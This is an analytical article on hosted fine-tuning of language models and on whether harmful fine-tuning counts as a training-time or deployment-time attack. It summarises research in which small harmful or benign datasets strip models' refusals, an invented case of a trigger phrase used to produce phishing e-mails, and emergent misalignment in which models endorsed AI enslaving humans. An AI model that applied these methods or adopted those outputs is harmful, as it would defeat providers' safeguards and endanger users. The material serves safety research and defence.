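# Hosted fine-tuning and the line between training-time and deployment-time attacks on AI

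## What happens in a hosted fine-tuning run

In hosted fine-tuning, an AI company trains one of its own models further on data that a customer supplies, then runs the resulting model on its servers for that customer. Each job, called a hosted fine-tuning run, begins with a request through the company's API (application programming interface), which other software uses to send prompts to the company's models and receive answers. Many security taxonomies classify attacks on AI by whether they occur while a model is being trained or after it has gone into use. Hosted runs are hard to classify this way because the customer is using a live service and the base model, from which the run starts, is already on the market, but the request starts training that produces a new model. Someone who submits harmful data through a hosted run is therefore using a deployed product and interfering with training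 at the same time.

### Parameters, inference and adapters

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, split into word fragments called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in grids called matrices. Training sets these numbers. The training code repeatedly runs the model on example text, measures how far its predictions are from the real continuation, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the gap. Inference is the use of the model after training, when it answers a user's prompt token by token. A clever prompt can change the answer, but it doesn't change the parameters, so the next user gets the same model.

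Fine-tuning is further training that starts from parameters set by an earlier training process. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) defines it as continuing training on a smaller, specialised dataset to suit a model to a particular task. A retailer might use it to give a support chatbot the company's tone. But the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also depends on its parameters, so further training can weaken it. In *Surgery*, a paper on defences, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples in each run and then counted unsafe replies to malicious instructions. The share of unsafe replies was 15.1% when the training data contained no harmful examples and 27.6% when 10% of the examples were harmful. They worked with openly available models rather than through a company's API, so the results illustrate the mechanism but do not measure any commercial service.

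If a provider changed every parameter for each customer, it would have to store a full copy of the model for each one. Many services instead train an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the fine-tuned model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, which is 1/256 as many. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* names LoRA as the method on its Foundry platform, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* has an "adapter size" setting that controls how many parameters the run can train. The "new model" from such a run may therefore be a small file that the provider combines with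 a base model it already holds. Customers cannot tell from querying the model whether it was built this way.

### The run, step by step

In February 2026 a developer posted the log of a fine-tuning job on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. The base model was GPT-4.1 mini, and the times are in Seoul time. The job failed near the end, which makes the order of events easy to see. The steps below follow OpenAI's service and mention Microsoft's and Google's where the division of work differs. OpenAI's service takes no new jobs after 6 January 2027, according to the company's *Deprecations* page.

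1. Upload. The customer writes a file of examples, one per line, and uploads it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50. The customer then requests a job, naming the base model, the file and the training method, and may adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data. The customer alone decides what the examples contain. The provider can read them, but it has to guess what they are for. In the log, the developer's request created the job at 15:31:07.

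2. Upload check. The provider's software tests the file's format and screens its content. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* the content screening is automatic and begins when the customer starts a job with the file, not when the file arrives. A file that has passed can serve for later jobs without delay. Validation in the forum log took seven seconds, ending at 15:31:14; no separate line records the content screening, so its exact timing is unclear. Customers see little of how it works. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer whose file OpenAI had rejected as unsafe reported that the same file had trained on GPT-3.5 without trouble and that OpenAI's own moderation model flagged none of the entries.

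3. Training. This began at 15:31:17, ten seconds after the developer created the job. The provider's code runs on the provider's machines, and the customer touches neither. What the customer gets is a set of progress figures: Microsoft, for example, shows the prediction error on each batch and the share of tokens the model got right. The customer can also cancel the job and, on some services, pause it. The log lists checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, at steps 873 and 1,746. OpenAI saves one after each full pass through the data, so this job evidently made two passes. Both checkpoints carry the time 16:18:34, however, which means that the log is a better guide to the order of events than to how long each part of the training took.

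4. Creation of the new model. The log records it at 16:18:34, about 47 minutes after training started. The provider stores the model and gives it a name. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the reference for the API, lists what comes back to the customer: a status, an error message if something went wrong, files of results, and the model's name. The weights are not on the list. From here on the customer can address the model but cannot open it, copy it or move it elsewhere.

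5. Post-training check. In the same second, 16:18:34, OpenAI's system began evaluating the model against the company's usage policies. OpenAI assesses fine-tuned models in 13 categories, among them hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks a model from deployment if too many of its answers fail in any one of them. The provider sets the tests and the pass marks, and the customer learns which categories fell short. Here the evaluation hit an internal error. A second attempt began at 16:29:37 and a third at 16:59:38, after which the job failed. This was a fault in the checking service and no evidence of a harmful model: other developers in the thread met the same error with entirely different datasets. A later thread, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, has a second log in which the creation of the model and the start of the evaluation again share a single second.

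6. First query. The customer sends a prompt addressed to the new model's name, exactly as it would to the base model. The provider computes the answer, so prompt and answer both pass through its servers. Microsoft puts a separate decision in between. An ordinary user of its platform may train a model, but deploying it takes the Owner role or another role with permission to deploy. The same holds for automatic deployment, which a customer can request when setting up the job. At Google the finished job returns a working endpoint, the address to which prompts go, and Google Cloud's *Deploy generative AI models* describes the deployment of tuned models as automatic. The developer's job in Seoul never got this far.

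7. Continued use. The customer decides who may use the model, whether its own staff or the public through an app. OpenAI keeps a fine-tuned model available until it retires the base model; Microsoft removes a deployment that has sat idle for more than 15 days but keeps the model itself, ready for the customer to deploy again. Both companies also accept a fine-tuned model as the starting point of another run, and the sequence can then begin again at the first step.

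Between the fourth and fifth steps, the model exists but has not yet passed its check. In the later thread, the author asked whether such a model is usable. OpenAI's description of paused jobs suggests that it is not, since pausing produces a snapshot that goes through safety screening, "after which it will be available". Microsoft also finishes its safety evaluations before a paused job yields a checkpoint that the customer can deploy. On this evidence, there is a short period between training and use when only the provider can do anything with the model.

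The answers a model gives in use can also become training data for the next round. OpenAI suggests that customers collect good answers from a large model and train a smaller one on them, and notes that one of its APIs stores answers for 30 days by default. Someone watching such an account would see ordinary queries first, then a training file made from the replies.

### Three kinds of run

In a supervised run, the customer supplies prompts and the answers it wants. The training code raises the probability the model assigns to each token of those answers. Microsoft's sample file trains a sarcastic chatbot. When asked for the biggest ocean, the chatbot names the Pacific and adds that it is hardly a small pond. After enough such examples, the model answers sarcastically even when a question was not in the file. OpenAI also offers supervised fine-tuning with images, which works the same way.

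In a preference run, each record contains a prompt and two answers, one of which the customer has marked as better. Training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* gives the example of a question about whether San Francisco is cold today, with a proper forecast as the preferred reply and a bare "not particularly cold" as the other. A setting called beta, between 0 and 2, controls how closely the new model keeps to its earlier behaviour, with higher values keeping it closer. Swapping the labels on the two answers would train the model towards the opposite preference, even though the text is the same.

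For a reinforcement run, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a procedure for scoring answers. The grader can be a text comparison, a short program or another language model. During training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the training code changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In OpenAI's worked example, half of the score depends on whether the model chose the correct label, and the other half depends on how a second model rates the explanation.

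Reinforcement runs make it harder to say where training stops and use begins, because the model answers prompts throughout the run. OpenAI publishes timings for one training step from a real reinforcement job. The step took about 732 seconds, including 227 seconds generating answers and 402 updating the model, so nearly a third of the time was spent on inference. The answers the model learns from are generated during the run and need not appear in the uploaded file. The customer shapes them through the grader.

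### Who controls what, compared with other kinds of training

A hosted run can be compared with two more familiar situations. In one, a laboratory trains its own model from scratch. In the other, someone downloads the model weights a developer has published and fine-tunes the model on a private machine.

| | Laboratory training its own model | Hosted fine-tuning run | Fine-tuning downloaded weights |
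|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the training data | Laboratory | Customer | The person who downloaded them |
| Controls the training code | Laboratory | Provider, with a few settings open to the customer | The same person |
| Holds the finished weights | Laboratory | Provider | The same person |
| Hosts the model | Laboratory, or a firm it hires | Provider | The same person, or a host of their choice |
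| Can stop the model before use | Laboratory | Provider, or the customer | The same person |

The laboratory may gather its data from strangers, for instance by copying text from the web, but it decides what to keep and controls every later step. When developers download a model's weights, control is just as concentrated, but they hold it instead. In Twinkle's *Qwen3.5 Training Best Practices*, a guide to fine-tuning an open-weight model, developers write each training step into their own program. The guide's example trains an adapter for a model of four billion parameters across eight data-centre graphics processors, each using about 18 gigabytes of memory. The model's original developer sees none of this and cannot recall the model.

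In a hosted fine-tuning run, the customer controls the data and the provider controls nearly everything else. A hostile customer can choose the examples freely but has no control over the code, the weights or the servers. The provider can refuse the file, stop the job, withhold the model or shut it off later. Liu and colleagues conclude from this arrangement that the provider is completely responsible for safety. The division of control doesn't support a conclusion that strong, since only the customer knows why it chose the examples. Their claim is easier to defend if it is about who has the means to intervene.

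Some services leave the training program to the customer. Tinker, from the company Thinking Machines, fine-tunes open-weight models on the company's hardware. According to Thinking Machines' *What is Tinker?*, the customer supplies the data and writes the training loop and the loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces), while the company provides the computing and deals with hardware failures. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* contrasts this with services where the customer uploads data and the company does the rest. A Tinker customer can decide during the run what goes into each batch, so a provider that inspected only a file at the start would miss much of the training data.

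## What "training stage" and "deployment stage" mean

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms. It is the taxonomy of attacks on AI that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025. The training stage is the part of a machine learning pipeline in which a model learns parameters that minimise its error, as measured by an objective function (a formula for scoring the model against the training data). The deployment stage is the part in which the model goes into "a live or real-world environment for use". The glossary's two examples are building the model into a company's application and making it available to end users through an API.

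Vassilev and colleagues describe "one major division" between attacks on generative AI that target the training stage and those that target inference during the deployment stage. They put fine-tuning in the training stage, where it often follows pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from very large amounts of text. They also classify attacks by the type of AI system and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

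The previous edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, January 2024) defined deployment as the stage in which "the model is deployed on new data", meaning that someone runs a finished model on new inputs. The 2025 edition changed this to a status. A model can be available through an API even when nobody is using it, and it keeps that status while training jobs run. The stages could overlap under the old wording too, since a base model goes on answering other customers' prompts during a training run, but readers had less reason to count the run itself as part of deployment. The 2025 edition keeps the older description in its chapter on predictive AI, where the division between training and deployment works best.

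### Why the division suited older systems

Predictive systems, such as spam filters and malware detectors, sort or score things, and early research on attacks was mostly about them. In *SoK*, a 2018 survey, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues describe such a model as a function h with parameters θ, which turns an input x into a prediction h<sub>θ</sub>(x). During training, a learning algorithm uses data to choose θ. Once training ends, θ stays fixed, and the model computes h<sub>θ</sub>(x) for new inputs. An attacker who wants to change θ therefore has to reach the data or the learning code before training ends. After that, an attacker can only choose x or study the outputs to learn about the model.

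A vendor might sell a malware detector to companies. To poison the detector, an attacker has to get mislabelled files into the vendor's collection before training ends. Getting a virus past the finished product takes only access to the product and a virus to alter until the detector passes it. The two attacks need different access at different times and may well come from different people. Knowing the stage is very useful to a defender here, because vetting the file collection does nothing against the altered virus.

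The division had exceptions even then. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, such as a small white square in some of the images, and later gives the finished model an input with the same pattern. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. They still classify backdoors as poisoning, so the category reflects only the training half of the attack.

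The other exception is a system that never stops training. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used a network intrusion detector as their running example and pointed out that some detectors keep learning from the traffic they watch. This lets a detector adapt, but it also lets an attacker steer it, and they warned that a gradual attack may be hard to notice. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a separate work with the same title as NIST's, built a taxonomy for these continuously trained systems from a talk given in 2010. In 2018, Papernot and colleagues reported that attackers had steered real spam filters and intrusion detectors this way. So researchers knew it was always an approximation to say that training ended before users arrived.

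Barreno and colleagues avoided the problem by sorting attacks by their effect on training rather than by date. They called an attack causative if it alters the training process through influence over the training data, and exploratory if it probes the system without altering training. By their definition, a harmful hosted fine-tuning run is causative even if the base model is already on the market.

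A hosted run still differs from the self-training detector. All the detector's users share one model, so poisoning it changes what they all get. A hosted run leaves the live model unchanged and produces a second model for the customer who requested it.

### The argument that a run meets both definitions

A hosted run belongs to the training stage because Vassilev and colleagues list fine-tuning there. Placing it in the deployment stage as well is an inference from their definitions, and the argument for it has three premises.

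First, the model learns parameters during the run. A supervised run fits NIST's definition exactly, because the code adjusts parameters to reduce the error on the customer's examples. An adapter's small matrices count as parameters too. A reinforcement run fits slightly less neatly, because the code raises a score and the definition is about lowering an error. But raising a score is equivalent to lowering its negative, and the 2025 taxonomy's example of a language model training pipeline includes a reinforcement learning step.

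Second, the base model is already available to users during fine-tuning. The customer normally picks it from a list of models that the provider sells through its API, and NIST gives availability through an API as one of its two examples of deployment.

Third, the attacker acts as a user of that API. A hostile customer has a paid account, so they do not have to break into the provider's systems, or plant text on a website and hope that the provider copies it. NIST gives the API as an example of deployment, so the classification depends little on the exact words, although a developer who orders a training job is arguably not an "end user" and the request goes to a different part of the API from an ordinary prompt.

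If all this is right, the run takes place in both stages at once, but only because "a model" refers to different things in the two definitions. The copy is learning while the base is live, so neither model is in both stages.

How much this matters depends on whether the copy is a separate model, which is unclear. Vassilev and colleagues define fine-tuning as adapting a pre-trained model, which suggests a single model that changes. With an adapter, the copy may also do most of its computing with weights that serve other customers. But the provider gives the copy its own name, and the copy can behave quite differently from the base. The safest statement is that the fine-tuning run meets both definitions, while the base and the copy each meet one.

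The division between attacks is also narrower than the glossary's definitions. Vassilev and colleagues put attacks that target inference on the deployment side, and a customer who uploads harmful examples is not yet attacking anyone's inference. So a fine-tuning run can fall within both stages, while the upload by itself falls only on the training side.

### Cutting the run in two

The strongest objection is that none of this is needed, because a hosted run is simply a training job whose result someone later uses. On this view, training ends when the new model is created, deployment begins with the first query, and the post-training check falls between them. The stages only seem to overlap because two events have been given the same name.

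This view has good precedent. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack meant to make a predictive system unusable can begin at training time even though its effects usually appear at deployment. Data poisoning, for example, is still classified as a training-time attack. The split also describes the computation correctly, since the parameters change during training and stay fixed during deployment. The answers a model writes during a reinforcement learning run pose little difficulty for it, since they go to a grader and not to users.

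But the split loses the connection between the parts. In the malware example, the poisoner and the people who later run the detector are strangers. In a hosted run, a single customer can write the examples, start the job and send the queries, all from one account and as steps in one plan. If the two parts are treated separately, the plan looks like a training job with some odd data, followed by some prompts that a private model happened to answer. It is hard to understand what happened from either record alone. The harm also usually depends on both parts, because a copy that nobody queries injures no one, and the base model might well refuse the same prompts.

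The split between training and deployment is still useful because it shows when the parameters changed, and therefore which checks the provider could have made beforehand. It also suits cases where the two stages involve different people. For example, a careless customer might train a support chatbot that loses some of its refusals, and a stranger might then discover this through the customer's app. Two records describe this case better than one because the customer and the stranger had no shared plan.

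The objection is right about the computation, but it is a weaker account of an attack that one person planned from start to finish, unless whoever keeps the records also links the attack's two parts.

### Four things "stage" can mean

Part of the trouble is that people use "stage" to answer at least four different questions.

In one sense, a model is in the training stage while its parameters are changing, and in the deployment stage while they stay fixed and it answers prompts. Papernot and colleagues use this sense in their account of θ, the model's parameters.

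The terms can also separate a base model that is still inside the company from one that has been released. NIST's 2025 wording about live environments and APIs refers to this distinction.

"Stage" can also refer to the timing of an attack. This means recording both when the attacker acts and when someone is harmed, because the first may come long before the second. Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, lists separately where each risk is introduced, where it is exposed and where someone can mitigate it. Data poisoning, for instance, can be introduced before a company has even collected the data. It may be exposed while the company filters the data or trains the model, or only later, when the finished model behaves strangely. Mitigation is worth listing separately because it can happen at a different stage from the attack. Prompt injection, in which an attacker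 hides instructions in the text a model reads, happens during use, but Google lists training and tuning among the ways to make a model more resistant to it. Google's entries name parts of a system more often than times, but the same separation works for time.

Finally, "stage" can refer to who is responsible for a risk. Google's *Risks*, a companion page, divides risks between model creators, who train or develop models, and model consumers, who build products with them, according to who can address each risk. It assigns data poisoning to creators alone, denial of service (flooding a model with requests until it stops responding) to consumers alone, and prompt injection to both. Google divides the work between organisations, but a provider could draw a similar line internally, between the people who train models and the people who run the API.

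In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) use eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. They write that these are "not merely chronological" but also security boundaries, or points where trust can fail. For each attack, they record the attacker's capability and the layer of defence separately from the stage, and they count fine-tuning access as one of the capabilities.

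In this invented example, a provider released its base model in January. On a Monday in September, a customer uploads 2,000 examples of polite customer service, fifty of which also teach the model to drop its refusals whenever a prompt contains an odd phrase. Training runs from 10:00 to 10:45, and the fine-tuned copy passes the provider's tests, which don't include the phrase. On Friday the customer types the phrase and gets a batch of phishing e-mails, which trick people into giving away passwords. The customer sends them out the same day. The team that runs the provider's public API also handles fine-tuning, and the research group that trained the base model isn't involved.

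What stage was the job in at 10:30 on Monday?

| What "stage" refers to | Question | Answer for the invented job |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Are parameters changing? | Yes, so training |
| Release | Is the base model on the market? | Yes, since January, so deployment |
| Timing of the attack | When does the attacker act, and when does harm appear? | The attack begins in training on Monday; the harm appears in deployment on Friday |
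| Responsibility | Which team has to deal with it? | The API team, so deployment |

Each answer can change while the others stay the same. If the provider made its research group responsible for screening uploads, responsibility would move to the training stage, but the computation would not change. If the provider ran the job for a trusted tester on an unreleased model, only the answer about release would have to change. Calling the incident a "training-time attack" would be accurate about the parameters, but it might send the investigation to a research group that had never seen the file.

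### The life of the base model and the life of the copy

In the table, the answer about computation concerns the copy, and the answer about release concerns the base model. At 10:30 on Monday, the base model has been on sale for eight months, but the copy will not be finished for another fifteen minutes. That time is therefore "before deployment" for the copy but not for the base model.

Some researchers define the stages relative to the fine-tuning run. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the process into phases before, during and after tuning, and places attacks through a fine-tuning interface in the middle phase. The age of the base model does not affect this classification.

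A fine-tuned copy of a model can still be in development while its base model is in everyday use. When Microsoft introduced a cheaper kind of deployment for testing fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models, the base models were already ordinary commercial products. Microsoft suggested that customers use the new deployment type to compare several fine-tuned copies and choose which one to promote "from development to production".

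A fine-tuned model can keep running after its base model retires, depending on the provider. OpenAI withdraws a fine-tuned model when it retires the base, but Microsoft puts fine-tuned models on a separate schedule. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) wrote that the company had already promised to keep fine-tuned models running after their base models retire. The post also extended training on two older models for existing customers.

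Under Microsoft's general rule, training on a base model remains available at least until the model retires, and could continue afterward. A retired model on Microsoft's platform returns an error message for every prompt. If a customer started a training run on a retired model, the run would follow the same steps and change the parameters in the same way as any other hosted run. But the base model would no longer be live, so the argument that the run also belongs to the deployment stage would fail.

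## Poisoning, misuse or accident: who supplied the data and who is harmed

An investigator who knows the stage of a hosted run knows when the parameters changed, but must still find out who wrote the examples, what that person wanted and whom the run harmed. The answers can differ even when the file is the same. For instance, developers often use Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, to make models more helpful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that training on it also made GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, comply with many more harmful requests.

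A provider could receive the same file in three different situations. An honest customer might upload Alpaca for its intended purpose, or a hostile customer might upload it for the side effect. Qi and colleagues warn that attackers could look for the harmless datasets that do the most damage. Someone else could also publish such a dataset and wait for unsuspecting customers to train on it. Qi and colleagues don't discuss this last case, but it follows easily from their warning.

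### The three roles of the customer

| Customer's role | Attacker | Victim | Broken rule | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The customer | The provider, and anyone the customer harms with the model | The provider's usage policy | The provider |
| Victim of tampering | An outside contributor of data | The customer, its users and the provider | The terms on which the contributor supplied the data | The customer, by checking its sources; the provider, by checking the file or the model |
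| Honest user of harmless data | Nobody | The customer and its users | Perhaps none, until the model gives a prohibited answer | Whoever tests the finished model |

A hostile customer knows what happened and has no reason to report it, which leaves the provider as the only other party likely to notice before the model harms someone.

Tampering is possible because customers seldom write all their examples themselves. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, organisations typically rely on crowdworkers or open-source communities for data and find it difficult to vet. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) describes "malicious contributors" who alter a fraction of the data that a customer collects but have no access to the training. The adversary in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) has similar limits. They can add examples, but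 they can't change the base model's weights or the training algorithm, or choose the order of the examples. They aim to make the finished model insert biased content into its answers on one kind of task. The customer has a better chance than the provider of spotting odd examples because it knows where each one came from and what it should look like.

As an example of an honest user, Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high school students. The company trusts the base model's safety and takes no precautions of its own. Fine-tuning weakens that safety without the company noticing, and the chatbot gives students harmful material unrelated to their lessons. Reading the training file would not have revealed the problem, because there was nothing wrong with the data.

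*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) divides the field in nearly the same way, into malicious fine-tuning, contamination by an outsider, and "imperfect curation", in which nobody intends harm. Its example of the last is a company that trains a news-editing model on a collection of articles that leans to one political side. This is a milder problem than the school chatbot's, since a careful editor could find the slant by reading the articles.

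### The 2023 experiments and what came after

Qi and colleagues published their results in October 2023, soon after OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers. They worked as customers, uploading files through the API, and could change only one setting, the number of passes through the data. For the main attack, they took harmful requests with compliant answers from a public Anthropic dataset and added an instruction to each to always do what the user asks.

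To measure the effect, they collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5, so it measured how often the model broke the providers' own rules.

The original model had a harmfulness rate of 1.8%. Five passes through ten examples, costing less than $0.20, raised the rate to 88.8%, and a hundred examples raised it to 91.8%. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the model had lost its refusals in general. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, makes this point with requests for bomb-making instructions and malware. The researchers had not trained the model on either task, and they concluded that fine-tuning had mostly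 removed safeguards and exposed behaviour that was already there.

The ordinary datasets did less damage, but still a lot. One pass through Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass through Dolly, a similar public dataset, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. (The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.) Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose its earlier safety training as it learns the new task, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. They told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing, so the figures describe the service as it was in 2023.

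Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found the same side effect in a newer model, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. In *Safety at One Shot*, they fine-tuned it through the API on harmless examples of database queries, and the share of malicious instructions it followed rose from 0% to 12.4%. Alpaca caused a larger increase in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this is weak evidence that newer models are less affected, because the data and the method of judging were both different.

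The same researchers also trained an open-weight Llama model with eight billion parameters on school maths problems. The model followed 1.5% of malicious instructions before training and 7.6% after training on the maths alone. When 100 harmful examples were mixed into the maths, it followed 93.6%. Its maths accuracy was 84.9% without the harmful examples and 84.7% with them. A customer who tested only the maths would have missed the problem, whether the harmful examples came from a saboteur or from careless data collection.

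Longer training makes the accident worse. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model of the same size for 20 passes. The share of malicious instructions it followed rose from 1.5% to 14.5% with maths data and to 45.0% with code. They found that training on the task often pushes the parameters partly against the directions that would strengthen refusals, and they propose this as the reason. A customer who keeps training to improve a model's maths may therefore be gradually undoing its refusals.

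### Whether "poisoning" is the right word

In the usual picture of data poisoning, as with the malware detector, an outsider corrupts data that someone else has collected for training. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), for example, notes that companies trained models such as ChatGPT on data from users, crowdworkers and the web, and shows that an outsider can change how a model treats a chosen phrase by adding as few as one hundred examples. The company neither wants this nor knows about it. A customer whose contractor has tampered with the training file is in the same position, so "poisoning" fits that case too.

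The hostile customer is harder to fit in, because the person who supplies the bad data also wants the model that comes out.

The argument for still calling this poisoning is that in a hosted run the provider does the training, and it doesn't want the harmful examples any more than ChatGPT's makers wanted an outsider's. The provider can therefore count as the deceived trainer and the customer as the outsider. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that these providers are directly responsible for what the models produce, since harmful answers may lead to legal liability. On this view, untrusted data has corrupted a model the provider is responsible for, and it matters little that the customer is pleased with it.

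Formal definitions of poisoning are also broad enough to cover an attacker who is the model's own user. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an attacker who adds or modifies training samples so that the learned parameters produce failures or misbehaviour the attacker has chosen. The survey lists removing refusals among the typical aims.

But in the survey's account, the poisoned model also behaves normally on its ordinary tasks, which makes sense if a victim has to go on using it without suspicion. A hostile customer doesn't need to fool the model's user. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) describes harmful fine-tuning as a training-time attack that takes place after a model's release and doesn't require stealth. Someone who has downloaded the weights plainly doesn't need stealth, but a customer using hosted fine-tuning may have to disguise the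 training file to get past the provider's checks.

The word "poisoning" can also mislead people about whom to trust. Someone who hears that a customer has a poisoned dataset will probably think of the customer as the victim. A provider that assumed this might warn the customer and so alert the attacker. Qi and colleagues avoid the problem by describing their attacker's aim as jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. That term suits their experiment better because all ten of their examples were harmful and there was no honest dataset to corrupt.

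"Poisoning" describes what happened to the parameters well enough, but it doesn't make clear who wronged whom. A writer can fix this by naming the parties, as in "data poisoning by the customer against the provider". NIST's taxonomy is relevant here because it treats control of the training data and control of the model as separate capabilities. The word is wrong for an honest customer with harmless data, since there is no adversary, and *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* stretches it considerably by including imperfect curation.

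### Insecure code and intent

So far, "intent" has meant what the customer wanted. It can also mean the intent a model appears to have in its training examples, and there is experimental evidence that this kind of intent changes the result.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The researchers first circulated the finding in February 2025, and *Nature* published the current version in January 2026.

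As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time. It also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that another model judged them harmful, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

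They then trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. This model did not show the broad misbehaviour. They hypothesise that a model learns the assistant's apparent intent from the examples as well as their content. That intent looks malicious when the assistant secretly gives people dangerous code, but helpful when they have asked for it.

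This tests the intent that the examples suggest, which may be quite different from the customer's own. Betley and colleagues wanted to study the problem and produced a badly misaligned model, but a criminal who labelled every flaw as teaching material might not produce one. The outcome also depends partly on the base model, and so on choices the provider made before the customer arrived. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour is uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

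In another experiment, Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and misaligned and had it write number sequences. They then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The new model was also misaligned, most strongly when questions were formatted like the training data. The deleted instruction was the clearest evidence of purpose, and the provider never received it. Numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often in the data, but only a suspicious reviewer would see them as significant.

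The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests. Models that the researchers had trained to comply with such requests, as Qi and colleagues did, complied but weren't broadly misaligned. A model could therefore pass a test that only counts refusals and still suggest murder when asked for marriage advice. Betley and colleagues see a risk of both accidental failures and deliberate misuse, since companies often fine-tune on narrow tasks. They caution, however, that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

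### When only part of the file is harmful

Papers on defences usually avoid the question of motive and describe the file. In their standard threat model, a customer uploads n examples, of which a share p is harmful and the remaining 1 − p is benign. The arrangement was already in use in 2024, in *Booster* (2024), for example, which also assumes that the provider can't separate the two kinds of data. Supervised training then minimises the average error over the whole file:

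L(θ) = (1 − p) · L<sub>benign</sub>(θ) + p · L<sub>harmful</sub>(θ)

Here θ is again the parameters, and each L on the right is the average error on one kind of example. The training code treats the harmful examples exactly like the rest, so p acts as their weight in what the model learns.

The default training file in *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) has n = 1,000 and p = 0.2, meaning 800 maths problems and 200 harmful requests with compliant answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an older open-weight model, and then gave it 699 malicious prompts. With no harmful examples in the file, a moderation model flagged 2.05% of the answers, or about 14. The share rose to 10.68% at p = 0.05 and 23.94%, or about 167 answers, at p = 0.2.

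The share of harmful examples doesn't determine the damage alone. When Nguyen and colleagues kept p at 0.2 and made the file larger, the model became less safe, presumably because the number of harmful examples grew too. In the maths run in *Safety at One Shot*, the model followed almost every malicious instruction after training on a file with 100 harmful examples, which made up only 1.3% of the file if the researchers used the full training set of about 7,500 problems. The share needed also depends on the kind of damage. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared, so a mixture that destroys refusals may be far too weak to cause emergent misalignment.

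Several of these papers call the upload an attack while allowing that nobody may have intended one. Nguyen and colleagues write that a user may inject harmful data "intentionally or unintentionally", and they call the resulting datasets "poisoned" in either case. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, mentions users who pick up harmful examples by chance while collecting data and others who have no means of filtering what they upload. This usage is reasonable for designing a defence, because training on the same file with the same settings does the same damage whoever sent it. However, "attack" in this literature often describes the data rather than the customer's intent.

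The model also leaves out some cases, so a provider could measure p perfectly and still miss them. Nguyen and colleagues count an example as harmful only if it pairs a harmful prompt with an answer that complies. By that definition, p is zero for an ordinary maths dataset, even though training on maths can weaken refusals. It is also zero for the insecure code, because the users in those examples ask for ordinary help.

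### Naming a run when intent is unknown

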